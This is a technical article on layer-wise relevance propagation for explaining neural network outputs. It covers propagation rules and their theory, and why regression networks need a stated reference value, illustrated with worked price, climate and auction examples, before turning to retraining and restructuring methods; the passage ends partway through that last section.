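# Relevance Propagation for Regression Networks and for Recurrent Networks with Varying Numbers of Iterations

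## How relevance propagation works and why it began with image classifiers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains an individual output of a trained neural network by dividing it among the input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. It works backwards through the network one layer at a time, and the share it assigns to a neuron or an input feature is called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels had led an image classifier to its decision. Researchers have since applied it to networks that estimate quantities, such as a person's age or the energy of a molecule, and to networks that process sequences. The assumptions that the method's inventors could make about image classifiers may not hold for these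 networks.

### Two kinds of output and two kinds of network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activations (output values) of neurons in the layer below by weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of the networks in this literature that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For a neuron $k$,

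$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ the weight between the two neurons and $b_k$ the bias. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$.

In a feed-forward network, activations pass once through a fixed series of layers. A recurrent network applies the same block of neurons repeatedly, and each pass takes the previous pass's result as part of its input. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design for text and time series, carries an internal state from one item in a sequence to the next. LRP can handle such a network after unrolling, which means writing out each pass as a separate layer.

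Networks also differ in what their output means. A classifier computes a score for each category. Bach and colleagues assumed that a positive score means the object is present and a negative score means it is absent. Subtracting 0.5 from a probability makes it fit the same scheme. Many classifiers convert their scores to probabilities in a last step called softmax, and LRP normally starts from the score before that step. A regression network instead outputs a quantity with a unit, such as 1,200 dollars or 2,500 kilojoules per mole, and zero on that scale need not separate one answer from another.

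### The general formula

The output of a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, is easy to divide among the features because feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how fast the output changes with each feature. If a linear model's predicted price for a flat rises by 4,000 dollars per square metre of floor space, the sensitivity is 4,000 for every flat, but floor space contributes 200,000 dollars to the predicted price of a 50-square-metre flat and 400,000 dollars to that of a 100-square-metre flat.

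LRP applies the linear idea to one layer after another. The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself. Each neuron $k$ that holds relevance $R_k$ then passes it to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k .$$

The fraction is the share of $R_k$ that goes to neuron $j$. The outer sum adds up what neuron $j$ receives from all the neurons it feeds. Repeating this step back to the input gives every input feature a relevance.

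The fractions belonging to one neuron $k$ add up to one, so the neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has. The relevances in every layer therefore add up to the output $f(x)$. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this property, called conservation, to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it, so the same balance holds for the whole circuit.

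Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could satisfy it by spreading the output evenly over all pixels or by giving all of it to the first pixel. LRP is informative because it assigns relevance in proportion to contributions, while conservation keeps the total the same.

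In practice relevance is conserved only approximately, partly because of the bias. If the denominator $z_k$ includes the bias $b_k$, the neurons below receive $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$ in total. Take a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of 1, which give an output of 3. If its relevance is also 3, its inputs receive 3 and −1, a total of 2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. A negative bias has the opposite effect and adds relevance. Bach and colleagues allow the user to redistribute this remainder over the inputs.

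The other reason is a stabiliser that users add. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.99 add up to 0.01. If later layers assign that neuron a relevance of 1, its inputs receive 300 and −299. These still add up to 1, but such large shares of opposite sign are of little use as an explanation. Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the absolute value of the denominator prevents this but loses some relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the inputs receive about 5.88 and −5.86, and nearly all of the original 1 is lost. As $\varepsilon$ grows very large, the relevance passed to the inputs approaches zero.

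### Four propagation rules

A propagation rule specifies the fraction in the general formula. The table shows the four common rules applied to a neuron without bias. Its inputs contribute 3 and −1, so its output is 2, and its relevance is also 2. A superscript plus or minus denotes the positive or negative part of a number.

| Rule | Fraction of $R_k$ that goes to neuron $j$ | Relevances in the example |
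|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}$ | 3 and −1 |
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} \pm \varepsilon}$, with the sign of the sum | 2.4 and −0.8 ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) |
| Gamma | $\dfrac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}$ | 2.4 and −0.4 ($\gamma = 1$) |
| Alpha-beta | $\alpha \dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta \dfrac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ | 2 and 0 ($\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$); 4 and −2 ($\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$) |

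LRP-0 reproduces the contributions. The epsilon rule shrinks them, and the example loses 0.4 of its relevance. The gamma rule enlarges positive weights before it computes the shares. It gives the same result as LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$, and the result approaches 2 and 0 as $\gamma$ grows.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the input that pushed the neuron up receives the entire relevance of 2, and the input that held it down receives nothing. Under LRP-0 the same inputs get 3 and −1. Both results conserve relevance, but only LRP-0 shows that the second input counted against the output. In the original paper, Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of $\beta$ and write the constraint as $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta = -1$ is the $\beta = 1$ of later papers.

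Enlarging the positive side also limits how far shares can grow. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) proves such a limit for one step of the gamma rule. If the relevance from above is non-negative and, for every neuron, the negative contributions divided by $\gamma$ amount to at most a fraction $c$ of the positive ones, then no neuron below can receive more than $(1 + 1/\gamma)/(1 + 1/\gamma - c)$ times the relevance entering the step. In the example, $c$ is one third and the limit is 1.2 times 2, or 2.4, which is what the first input gets. LRP-0 has no comparable limit, as the 300 and −299 above show.

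Early users applied one rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that in deep networks LRP-0 produced noisy maps, while the alpha-beta rule produced clean maps that hardly changed with the category being explained. For a picture showing both a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" marked much the same areas. The usual remedy is to use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers further down, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much positive relevance fell inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects, and found that this combination located objects better than using one rule throughout.

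### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by intuition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues gave some of them a derivation in their 2015 paper, under the name deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slopes at a reference point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, the whole output lies in the slope terms, one per input, and each term can serve as a relevance:

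$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

A good root point is hard to find for an entire deep network, and the network's gradients are erratic. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore performs a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron, treating the neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant.

The running example shows how each rule implies a point. Let the neuron's two inputs have activations 3 and 1 and weights 1 and −1, so that the output is again 2.

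- LRP-0 corresponds to the point (0, 0). Both inputs drop to zero, and the differences of 3 and 1, times the weights, give 3 and −1.
- The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ corresponds to (1, 1). Only the input with the positive weight moves, it falls just far enough for the output to vanish, and the relevances are 2 and 0.
- The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to (0.6, 0.6), where the first input has moved by 2.4 and the second by 0.4.

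For the epsilon rule, the point is (0.6, 0.2), where the output is 0.4 instead of zero, and the stabiliser absorbs that 0.4 as relevance. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues argue for the epsilon and gamma rules because these rules' points lie closer to the actual activations than the origin does, so fewer irrelevant differences enter the explanation. Alpha-beta rules with $\beta$ above zero have no such derivation.

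How much support the Taylor derivation gives these rules is disputed. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that a ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and that the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. The rules do not enforce this. Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network with three layers. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the points had the same slopes as the input, while the theory requires all of them to. They also proved that if root points can vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. One untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but it does not show how badly the assumption fails in a large trained network. The derivation is best taken as a reason to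 try certain rules, and the relevance scores they produce still need to be tested.

### Three other ways to divide an output

Input×Gradient is one of three attribution methods often compared with LRP. It multiplies each feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$.

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path, usually a straight line, from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input. The baseline input stands for "nothing of interest"; for an image it might be all black. The formula is

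$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt .$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among cooperating players. For an input feature $i$, it is the average change in output when $i$ is added, over all orders in which the features could be added, with absent features set to zero or another baseline. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, favour it as a standard of comparison because it is the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms, including conservation. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so exact computation becomes infeasible for most problems beyond 15 or 20 inputs.

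For the neuron with activations 3 and 1, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero both give 3 and −1. The Shapley value instead averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If the first input is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and the second then lowers it to 2. If the second is added first, it changes nothing, because the ReLU turns −1 into 0, and the first then adds 2. The averages are 2.5 and −0.5, close to the 2.4 and −0.4 that the gamma rule gives. A single neuron is little evidence, but Letzgus and colleagues also report that larger values of $\gamma$, especially in lower layers, bring LRP closer to the Shapley value.

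That LRP-0 and Input×Gradient agree here is no accident. In a ReLU network without biases they are the same method, as Shrikumar and colleagues first noted in 2016. The proof works down from the output. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

$$R_k = a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value and whose slope with respect to itself is 1. For an active neuron without bias, the denominator in LRP-0 is simply $a_k$, and it cancels:

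$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \cdot a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

The last step is the chain rule of calculus. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to either calculation, since they hold no relevance and transmit no slope. The statement therefore also holds one layer further down, and repeating the argument extends it to the input, where it becomes $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Such a network also satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for any positive $t$, so doubling the input doubles the output. The slopes stay constant along the line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same relevances.

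The equality explains the noise in LRP-0 maps, because gradients in a deep network can jump between nearly identical inputs. For example, when the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ receives inputs of 1.01 and 1.00, Input×Gradient assigns the entire output to the first, and if the values are swapped it assigns everything to the second. Montavon and colleagues write this function as a small ReLU network in their 2017 tutorial. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ splits that network's output into 0.51 and 0.50, and the shares change smoothly as one input overtakes the other.

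### Why image classifiers suited the method

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on several kinds of classifier. In one experiment, the classifier had learned to distinguish image tiles containing polygons from tiles that contained circles or were empty. Pixels near polygons received positive relevance, pixels near circles received weakly negative relevance, and empty background stayed close to zero, although the classifier had not been given the shapes' locations. Other experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and a pre-trained network that sorted images into 1,000 categories.

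In all of these tasks, a score of zero marked the boundary between "present" and "absent", which Bach and colleagues describe as the state of maximal uncertainty. Dividing the score among the pixels therefore shows what moved the classifier away from that boundary. Montavon, Bach and colleagues kept a meaningful zero even when they trained a digit detector as a regression network in 2015. Its target was 100 if one of the digits 0 to 3 appeared in the image and 0 if none did, so zero still meant that there was nothing to explain. A price or a temperature has no such natural zero, so the user has to supply a reference value.

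Users of image classifiers also wanted a picture more than a set of amounts. Bach and colleagues divided the relevances by the largest absolute value in the image, so that all of them fell between −1 and 1, and then turned them into colours. As a result, an image with a score of 2 and an image with a score of 20 can produce identical heatmaps. The common tests did not depend on the amounts either. In pixel-flipping, one overwrites the pixels with the highest relevance first and records how quickly the score falls. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) used such a test on a classifier of small photographs. The area under the falling curve, where lower is better, was 37.1 for the epsilon rule and 56.1 for an alpha-beta rule. Both results depend only on the order of the pixels, so multiplying every relevance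 by ten would have left them unchanged. Someone who wants to know how many dollars of a predicted price are due to location needs the amounts to be right.

Finally, an image classifier applies the same layers in the same order to every picture. Bach and colleagues defined relevance propagation for computations that split into successive layers from the pixels to the score. Most of the later theory and testing concerned convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, and in 2017 Montavon and colleagues advised users to stay with model types on which LRP had already worked. The original rules also assume that a neuron adds up its inputs. In 2016 Binder and colleagues noted that these rules do not cover layers that multiply activations together, and they worked out a way to handle one such layer in image networks. An LSTM performs such multiplications at every step of the sequence.

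## Why a regression output needs a stated reference value

Even a linear model with two inputs needs a reference value. Suppose a model prices a flat at 50,000 dollars, plus 4,000 for each square metre of floor space, minus 10,000 for each kilometre from the city centre. It predicts 240,000 dollars for a flat of 60 square metres that is 5 kilometres out. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 240,000 dollars for floor space and −50,000 for distance, and the remaining 50,000 comes from the bias.

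These amounts compare the flat with one that has no floor space and stands in the exact centre. A buyer is more likely to ask why the first flat costs 10,000 dollars less than a flat of 70 square metres, 8 kilometres out, for which the model predicts a price of 250,000 dollars. In that comparison, floor space accounts for −40,000 dollars and distance for +30,000, so both signs have changed although the flat and the model are the same.

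The general formula for a linear model is

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline input, here the second flat. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the familiar answer $w_i x_i$ is the special case $x' = 0$, so it rests on a baseline that nobody has stated. With the average input as the baseline, the formula picks out the features whose departure from the average matters.

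The reference value in this example is 250,000 dollars, the output for the baseline input. This value alone does not determine the baseline input. A flat of 60 square metres, 4 kilometres out, also costs 250,000 dollars, and if that flat is the baseline, distance accounts for the whole −10,000 dollars.

People explain things in much the same way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a review by Miller, who found that human explanations are contrastive, meaning that they tell why one thing happened and not another. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person asking should choose the reference deliberately and not leave it to the method. In a clinical application, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares a patient's predicted risk with that of an average healthy patient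 and divides the difference among the clinical measurements.

### Units and the missing decision boundary

Letzgus and colleagues identify two differences between explaining a regression network and explaining a classifier. One is that when the output is a price or an energy, each relevance can have the same unit as the output, and people can use the amounts directly, for instance to price one component of a product.

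Conservation therefore matters more than it does for a heatmap. If the shares of a 200-dollar difference add up to 260 dollars, some of them must be wrong. A correct total is still no guarantee, because multiplying any set of scores by a suitable constant produces one. Letzgus and colleagues doubt that scores rescaled in this way reflect what each feature contributed, and they prefer methods that divide up the output by design, such as LRP, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. They also advise users who train on standardised targets to convert the output back to its original unit before explaining it. With a reference value $\tilde{y}$, the relevances should satisfy

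$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - \tilde{y}.$$

Unlike classification, regression also has no decision boundary to serve as a reference value, so the user has to state one. For example, they might ask why a system has a predicted energy of 2,500 kilojoules per mole rather than 1,000, or why an item is worth 1,200 dollars rather than its usual 1,000. Explaining the 1,200 dollars relative to zero mostly explains why the item has any value, which can hide the features behind the last 200 dollars.

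### One temperature explained four ways

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff used a climate network to demonstrate the effect of the baseline. Their data came from 80 simulations with one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100. The network received a map of yearly mean air temperature at 10,512 grid points from a single simulation and had to predict that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. It therefore had to recognise the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and disregard natural fluctuations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The network had only two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons. After training on 70 simulations, it had a mean absolute error of 0.068°C on the other ten.

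The network predicted 15.4°C for the 2022 map from the 80th simulation, which was almost exactly the true value. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction against four baseline maps, three of them from the same simulation.

| Baseline map | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | about +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
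| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a reference value of zero, the explanation shows only that the tropics and subtropics store heat, which keeps the Earth well above freezing. The 1850–1880 baseline is more useful for studying global warming. Switching to it makes the Himalayas important and many tropical regions unimportant, so rescaling the map for zero could not produce the map for the baseline.

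The nearer baselines also showed that the high latitudes contributed little to the difference from 1850–1880, although they had warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, yet the attributions did not highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard such fluctuations.

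The demonstration used Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by working backwards through the parts of a network. Both methods let the user choose the baseline. With the same baseline, they gave almost identical maps, probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear. The differences between the four explanations therefore come from the baselines. The experiment did not test LRP, which has no setting for a baseline input.

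### Why subtracting the reference value from the bias fails

An obvious way to give LRP a reference value is to subtract it from the bias of the output neuron. The network then outputs $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$, which is the quantity to be explained. Let the last layer compute $f(x) = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$. After the subtraction, LRP-0 assigns neuron $j$ in the layer below

$$R_j = \frac{a_j w_j}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'} + b - \tilde{y}}\,\big(f(x) - \tilde{y}\big) = a_j w_j .$$

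The denominator equals the new output, so the two cancel and the reference value disappears. All the lower layers receive the same relevance as before.

For example, suppose two neurons contribute 900 and 300 dollars to a price of 1,200, with no bias. Subtracting a reference value of 1,000 leaves an output of 200, but the neurons still receive 900 and 300. The remaining −1,000 goes to the bias, and no input feature accounts for it. Letzgus and colleagues describe the result as essentially the old explanation plus an unexplained term.

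Leaving the bias out of the denominator corrects the total but doesn't fix the explanation. The neurons now receive 150 and 50 dollars, which add up to 200 but keep the same three-to-one ratio as before. Every relevance has shrunk by the same factor, so a heatmap scaled by its largest absolute value looks identical. With a reference value of 1,300, the neurons would receive −75 and −25, and the heatmap's colours would simply be reversed. Subtracting an equal part of the reference value from every feature also gives the right total, but it assigns negative relevance to features that had no influence on the price.

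The activations still represent how the price differs from zero, so Letzgus and colleagues change the activations themselves by retraining the network or restructuring its last layers.

Subtracting the reference value does not help Integrated Gradients either, since a constant has no effect on slopes. The user instead has to choose a baseline input whose output equals the reference value. Many such inputs usually exist, such as the two flats priced at 250,000 dollars. Averaging the explanations over several of them makes the result depend less on any one choice, but takes more computation.

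### Zero inputs and opposing evidence

Under LRP's usual rules, the relevance of a measured input also depends on the zero point of its scale. An input of zero contributes nothing to the neurons it feeds, so LRP-0 and the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules all give it zero relevance. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand as 500 megawatts minus 10 for each degree Celsius. At 0°C, it predicts 500 megawatts and temperature receives no relevance, although predicted demand is 200 megawatts higher than at 20°C. If the same model takes its input in kelvin, with the bias adjusted so that the prediction is still 500 megawatts, temperature receives about −2,730 megawatts.

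*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) used such shifts to show that many attribution methods can give different explanations for models that behave identically. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) repeated the test on a classifier that judged whether circular or square frames covered more of an image. The frames had pixel values of 1 and the background 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel changed the frames' values to 0, and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate kept all predictions the same. Most LRP variants then assigned relevance only to the frames' edges. A variant that spreads relevance evenly over the inputs of the lowest layer avoided the problem but produced a coarser map.

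Zero can also be a sensible baseline. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that after standardisation an input of zero represents the variable's average, so a variable near its average rightly receives little relevance. Even then, the variables may never all be average at once.

The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ creates a different problem. It leaves out negative contributions, so every input receives either zero relevance or relevance with the same sign as the output. The resulting map cannot show which inputs raised a predicted temperature and which lowered it.

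The alpha-beta rule can even give a positive relevance to an input that lowers the output. For example, a network might have the output $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$, where input $x = 1$ produces $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$, and input $u = 4$ produces $h_3 = 4$. The output is then 2. LRP-0 gives $x$ a relevance of −2 and $u$ a relevance of 4. The alpha-beta rule leaves out $h_2$ and divides the output between $h_1$ and $h_3$, so $x$ receives 0.4 and $u$ receives 1.6.

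Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, observed this in a network trained on an artificial climate function for which they knew each input's true contribution. In one example the Atlantic lowered the output, but the rule marked the entire ocean as raising it. When the predicted value was negative, none of the relevances was positive. They did not find this mixing of signs when they applied the rule to a linear model. That fits the example above, where the mixing arises in the hidden layer.

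Dropping opposing evidence does less harm when the output cannot be negative and the user cares mainly about what raises it. Higgs and colleagues consider the rule a natural choice for a network by Hilburn and colleagues that estimates radar reflectivity, where the interest was in extreme values.

### Whether to use LRP unchanged

In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) raised an early objection to using LRP for regression. They used a rule that ignores negative weights and so loses opposing evidence. This suited their classifiers, because they wanted to see what made a category more likely. For regression, they wanted to know what raised and what lowered the output, and they concluded that researchers needed to develop a separate formulation of LRP. They acknowledged that others had already applied LRP to regression and that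 some variants keep negative relevance. Their objection is sound for the rule they used, but it does not apply to LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, which keep both signs.

As a workaround, Toms and colleagues suggested dividing a continuous output into categories and training a classifier. This gives a decision boundary but loses the amounts. Letzgus and colleagues point out that very different functions can share a boundary. For a price $P$, the functions $P$, $P^2/1000$ and $1000 + \tanh(P - 1000)$ all cross 1,000 at $P = 1000$. At a price of 1,200, they exceed 1,000 by 200, 440 and 1, so knowing which side of the boundary a price falls on does not determine how many dollars there are to divide among the inputs.

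Letzgus and colleagues' own objection also covers rules that keep both signs. They discourage applying any explanation method designed for classifiers to a regression network without adapting it, although they grant that doing so has sometimes produced useful insights.

One argument for using LRP unchanged is that its algebra works for any numerical output. *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula* (2020) adapts LRP to a network that predicts a geometric volume. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the output, so each input receives a fraction of the prediction. These fractions make sense for a volume because they are the same in litres and in cubic metres. They would make less sense for a temperature, because one degree is a larger fraction of 15.4°C than of 288.55 kelvin, which is the same temperature.

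An experiment also supports using LRP unchanged. On the artificial climate function, Mamalakis and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.8 between LRP-0's relevances and the true contributions. The inputs were departures from average sea temperature, and the function was zero when they were all zero, so LRP's built-in comparison was the right one. Correlation also ignores scale, so the result supports the pattern of the relevances more than their amounts.

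When a method has an explicit baseline, users can see what comparison it makes and change it. LRP's comparison is harder to identify. Mamalakis and colleagues describe LRP as having a zero baseline, but Higgs and colleagues note that this is true of LRP-0 and approximately true of the epsilon rule. Other rules imply a different reference point for each neuron, and these points need not correspond to any single input.

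An explicit baseline has its own problems. An average weather map may show a state that never occurs in the atmosphere, and the path used by Integrated Gradients can pass through physically impossible states even when both endpoints are realistic. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for large inputs. LRP needs only one backward pass, so Letzgus and colleagues adapted it to a reference value instead of abandoning it.

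## Retraining or rewriting a network to explain a prediction against a reference value

Letzgus and colleagues proposed two ways to change a network's activations so that LRP explains a prediction's distance from a chosen reference value instead of from zero. Retraining produces a substitute network whose output is the prediction minus the reference value. Restructuring keeps the trained weights and rewrites the last two layers so that they output this difference exactly. A later method, XpertAI, splits the output into ranges and lets the user choose which ranges to explain.

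### An auction with a known answer

Letzgus and colleagues use a small auction to show what the explanation should look like. One bidder offers 1,100 dollars for an item and another offers 900. The higher bid wins, so the price is 1,100. The seller would not have sold for less than 1,000 and wants to know who brought in the extra 100. The second bidder would not pay even 1,000, so the first should get credit for all 100 and the second for none.

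A network with three ReLU neurons computes this price exactly:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^+ + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^+ + \tfrac12 (x_2 - x_1)^+ .$$

The sum neuron has an activation of 2,000 and contributes 1,000, the average of the two bids. The neuron for $x_1 - x_2$ has an activation of 200 and contributes 100. The neuron for $x_2 - x_1$ receives −200 and stays at zero.

Suppose LRP explains the price relative to zero, with LRP-0 in the output layer and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ below it. The sum neuron's relevance of 1,000 splits into 550 and 450. The difference neuron's relevance of 100 goes entirely to the first bidder, because the second bid has a negative weight there. The bidders' relevances are therefore 650 and 450, the same as their Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Scaling them down to a total of 100 yields 59.1 and 40.9. Subtracting 500 from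 each original relevance instead yields 150 and −50, which wrongly attributes a loss to the second bidder.

The Shapley value does give the intended answer if one clips the function at the reference value:

$$g^+(x) = \max(0,\ f(x) - 1000).$$

Whichever bidder is added first raises this function from 0 to 100, and adding the second changes nothing. Without the clipping, the Shapley values would still be 650 and 450, because a constant cancels out when the function's value before adding a bidder is subtracted from its value after.

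Clipping also means the user doesn't have to search for a new baseline input, since the function is still zero when all inputs are zero. It works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction. Letzgus and colleagues accept that it can introduce a small bias of its own. They use clipping to compute the reference answers for their tests.

### Retraining and its loss function

Retraining fits a substitute network $\hat g(x; \theta)$, with parameters $\theta$, to the difference $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$. Training minimises

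$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\hat g(x_n;\theta) - g(x_n)\big)^2 \cdot 1\{\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if the example falls within a chosen band around the reference value and 0 otherwise. With a reference value of 1,000 dollars and a band from −300 to 500, the factor is 1 only for items that the original network prices between 700 and 1,500 dollars. The substitute can then specialise in the differences among these items. In their tests, Letzgus and colleagues rescaled the targets to run from 0 to 1 and used a lower limit of −0.3 and no upper limit. They started training from the original network's weights.

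Training could reduce the loss to zero just by lowering the output neuron's bias by 1,000, which would leave the explanation unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues therefore freeze the top layer's biases at their original values or add a penalty to the loss, so that the weights and activations have to change.

Even with those biases frozen, retraining can still produce a hidden neuron with a constant activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1,000, which has the same effect as a lower output bias. It is therefore worth checking how much relevance the biases in the lower layers absorb after retraining.

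The substitute also has to be more accurate than its original task requires. An average error of $50 is about 4% of a $1,200 price, but 25% of the $200 difference between that price and a $1,000 reference value.

A more serious risk is that the substitute reaches the same outputs in a different way. Suppose the original network prices flats by floor space, and all the large flats in the retraining data happen to have balconies. The substitute could then rely on balconies and still match every prediction. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Conversely, if the original network relies on balconies and the retraining data break the link between balconies and price, the substitute may stop relying on them, and its explanation would then hide the original's fault.

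A retrained network can match the original's outputs on familiar data but behave differently on other data. In Letzgus and colleagues' work on molecules, the two networks had nearly the same average error, but they predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts when one bond was stretched. Neither had seen stretched molecules in training.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related gap with a much cruder substitute, a linear model trained to imitate a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variance in those predictions but accounted for only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted to the costs directly. It missed only a small part of the variation in the network's output, but that part was important for the network's accuracy. A retrained network usually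 has the same architecture as the original and should lose less, so this result illustrates the kind of error to look for but is a poor guide to its size.

Retraining works with any architecture, but every new reference value requires another training run. For a large network this quickly becomes expensive.

### Restructuring the last two layers

Restructuring the network requires no further training, but the network must end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, which may include average pooling. Many image networks have this form.

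Let the last layer compute $y = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$. Subtracting the reference value from the bias did not help, so Letzgus and colleagues distribute it over the activations:

$$y - \tilde y = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_j + b, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j \tilde a_j w_j = \tilde y .$$

The numbers $\tilde a_j$ form a reference activation vector, which represents the reference value in terms of the neurons that feed the output. Many vectors satisfy the condition, and each leads to a different explanation.

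Letzgus and colleagues choose one by a procedure they call flooding. It lowers all activations by the same amount $t$, replaces any negative results with zero, and adjusts $t$ until the condition holds:

$$\tilde a_j = \max(0,\ a_j - t).$$

For a positive $t$, the part of each neuron's activation left to explain is $a_j - \tilde a_j = \min(a_j, t)$. Flooding thus caps every activation at $t$ and assigns the excess to the reference value. The reasoning is that large activations represent coarse effects, such as the item having any value at all, while small ones represent the finer differences that a nearby reference value is meant to bring out.

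In the auction, $t$ has to satisfy

$$\tfrac12(2000 - t) + \tfrac12(200 - t) = 1000,$$

so $t = 100$. The reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0. The sum neuron and the active difference neuron each keep an activation of 100, which contributes 50 dollars to the output. Together they account for the 100 dollars above the reference value.

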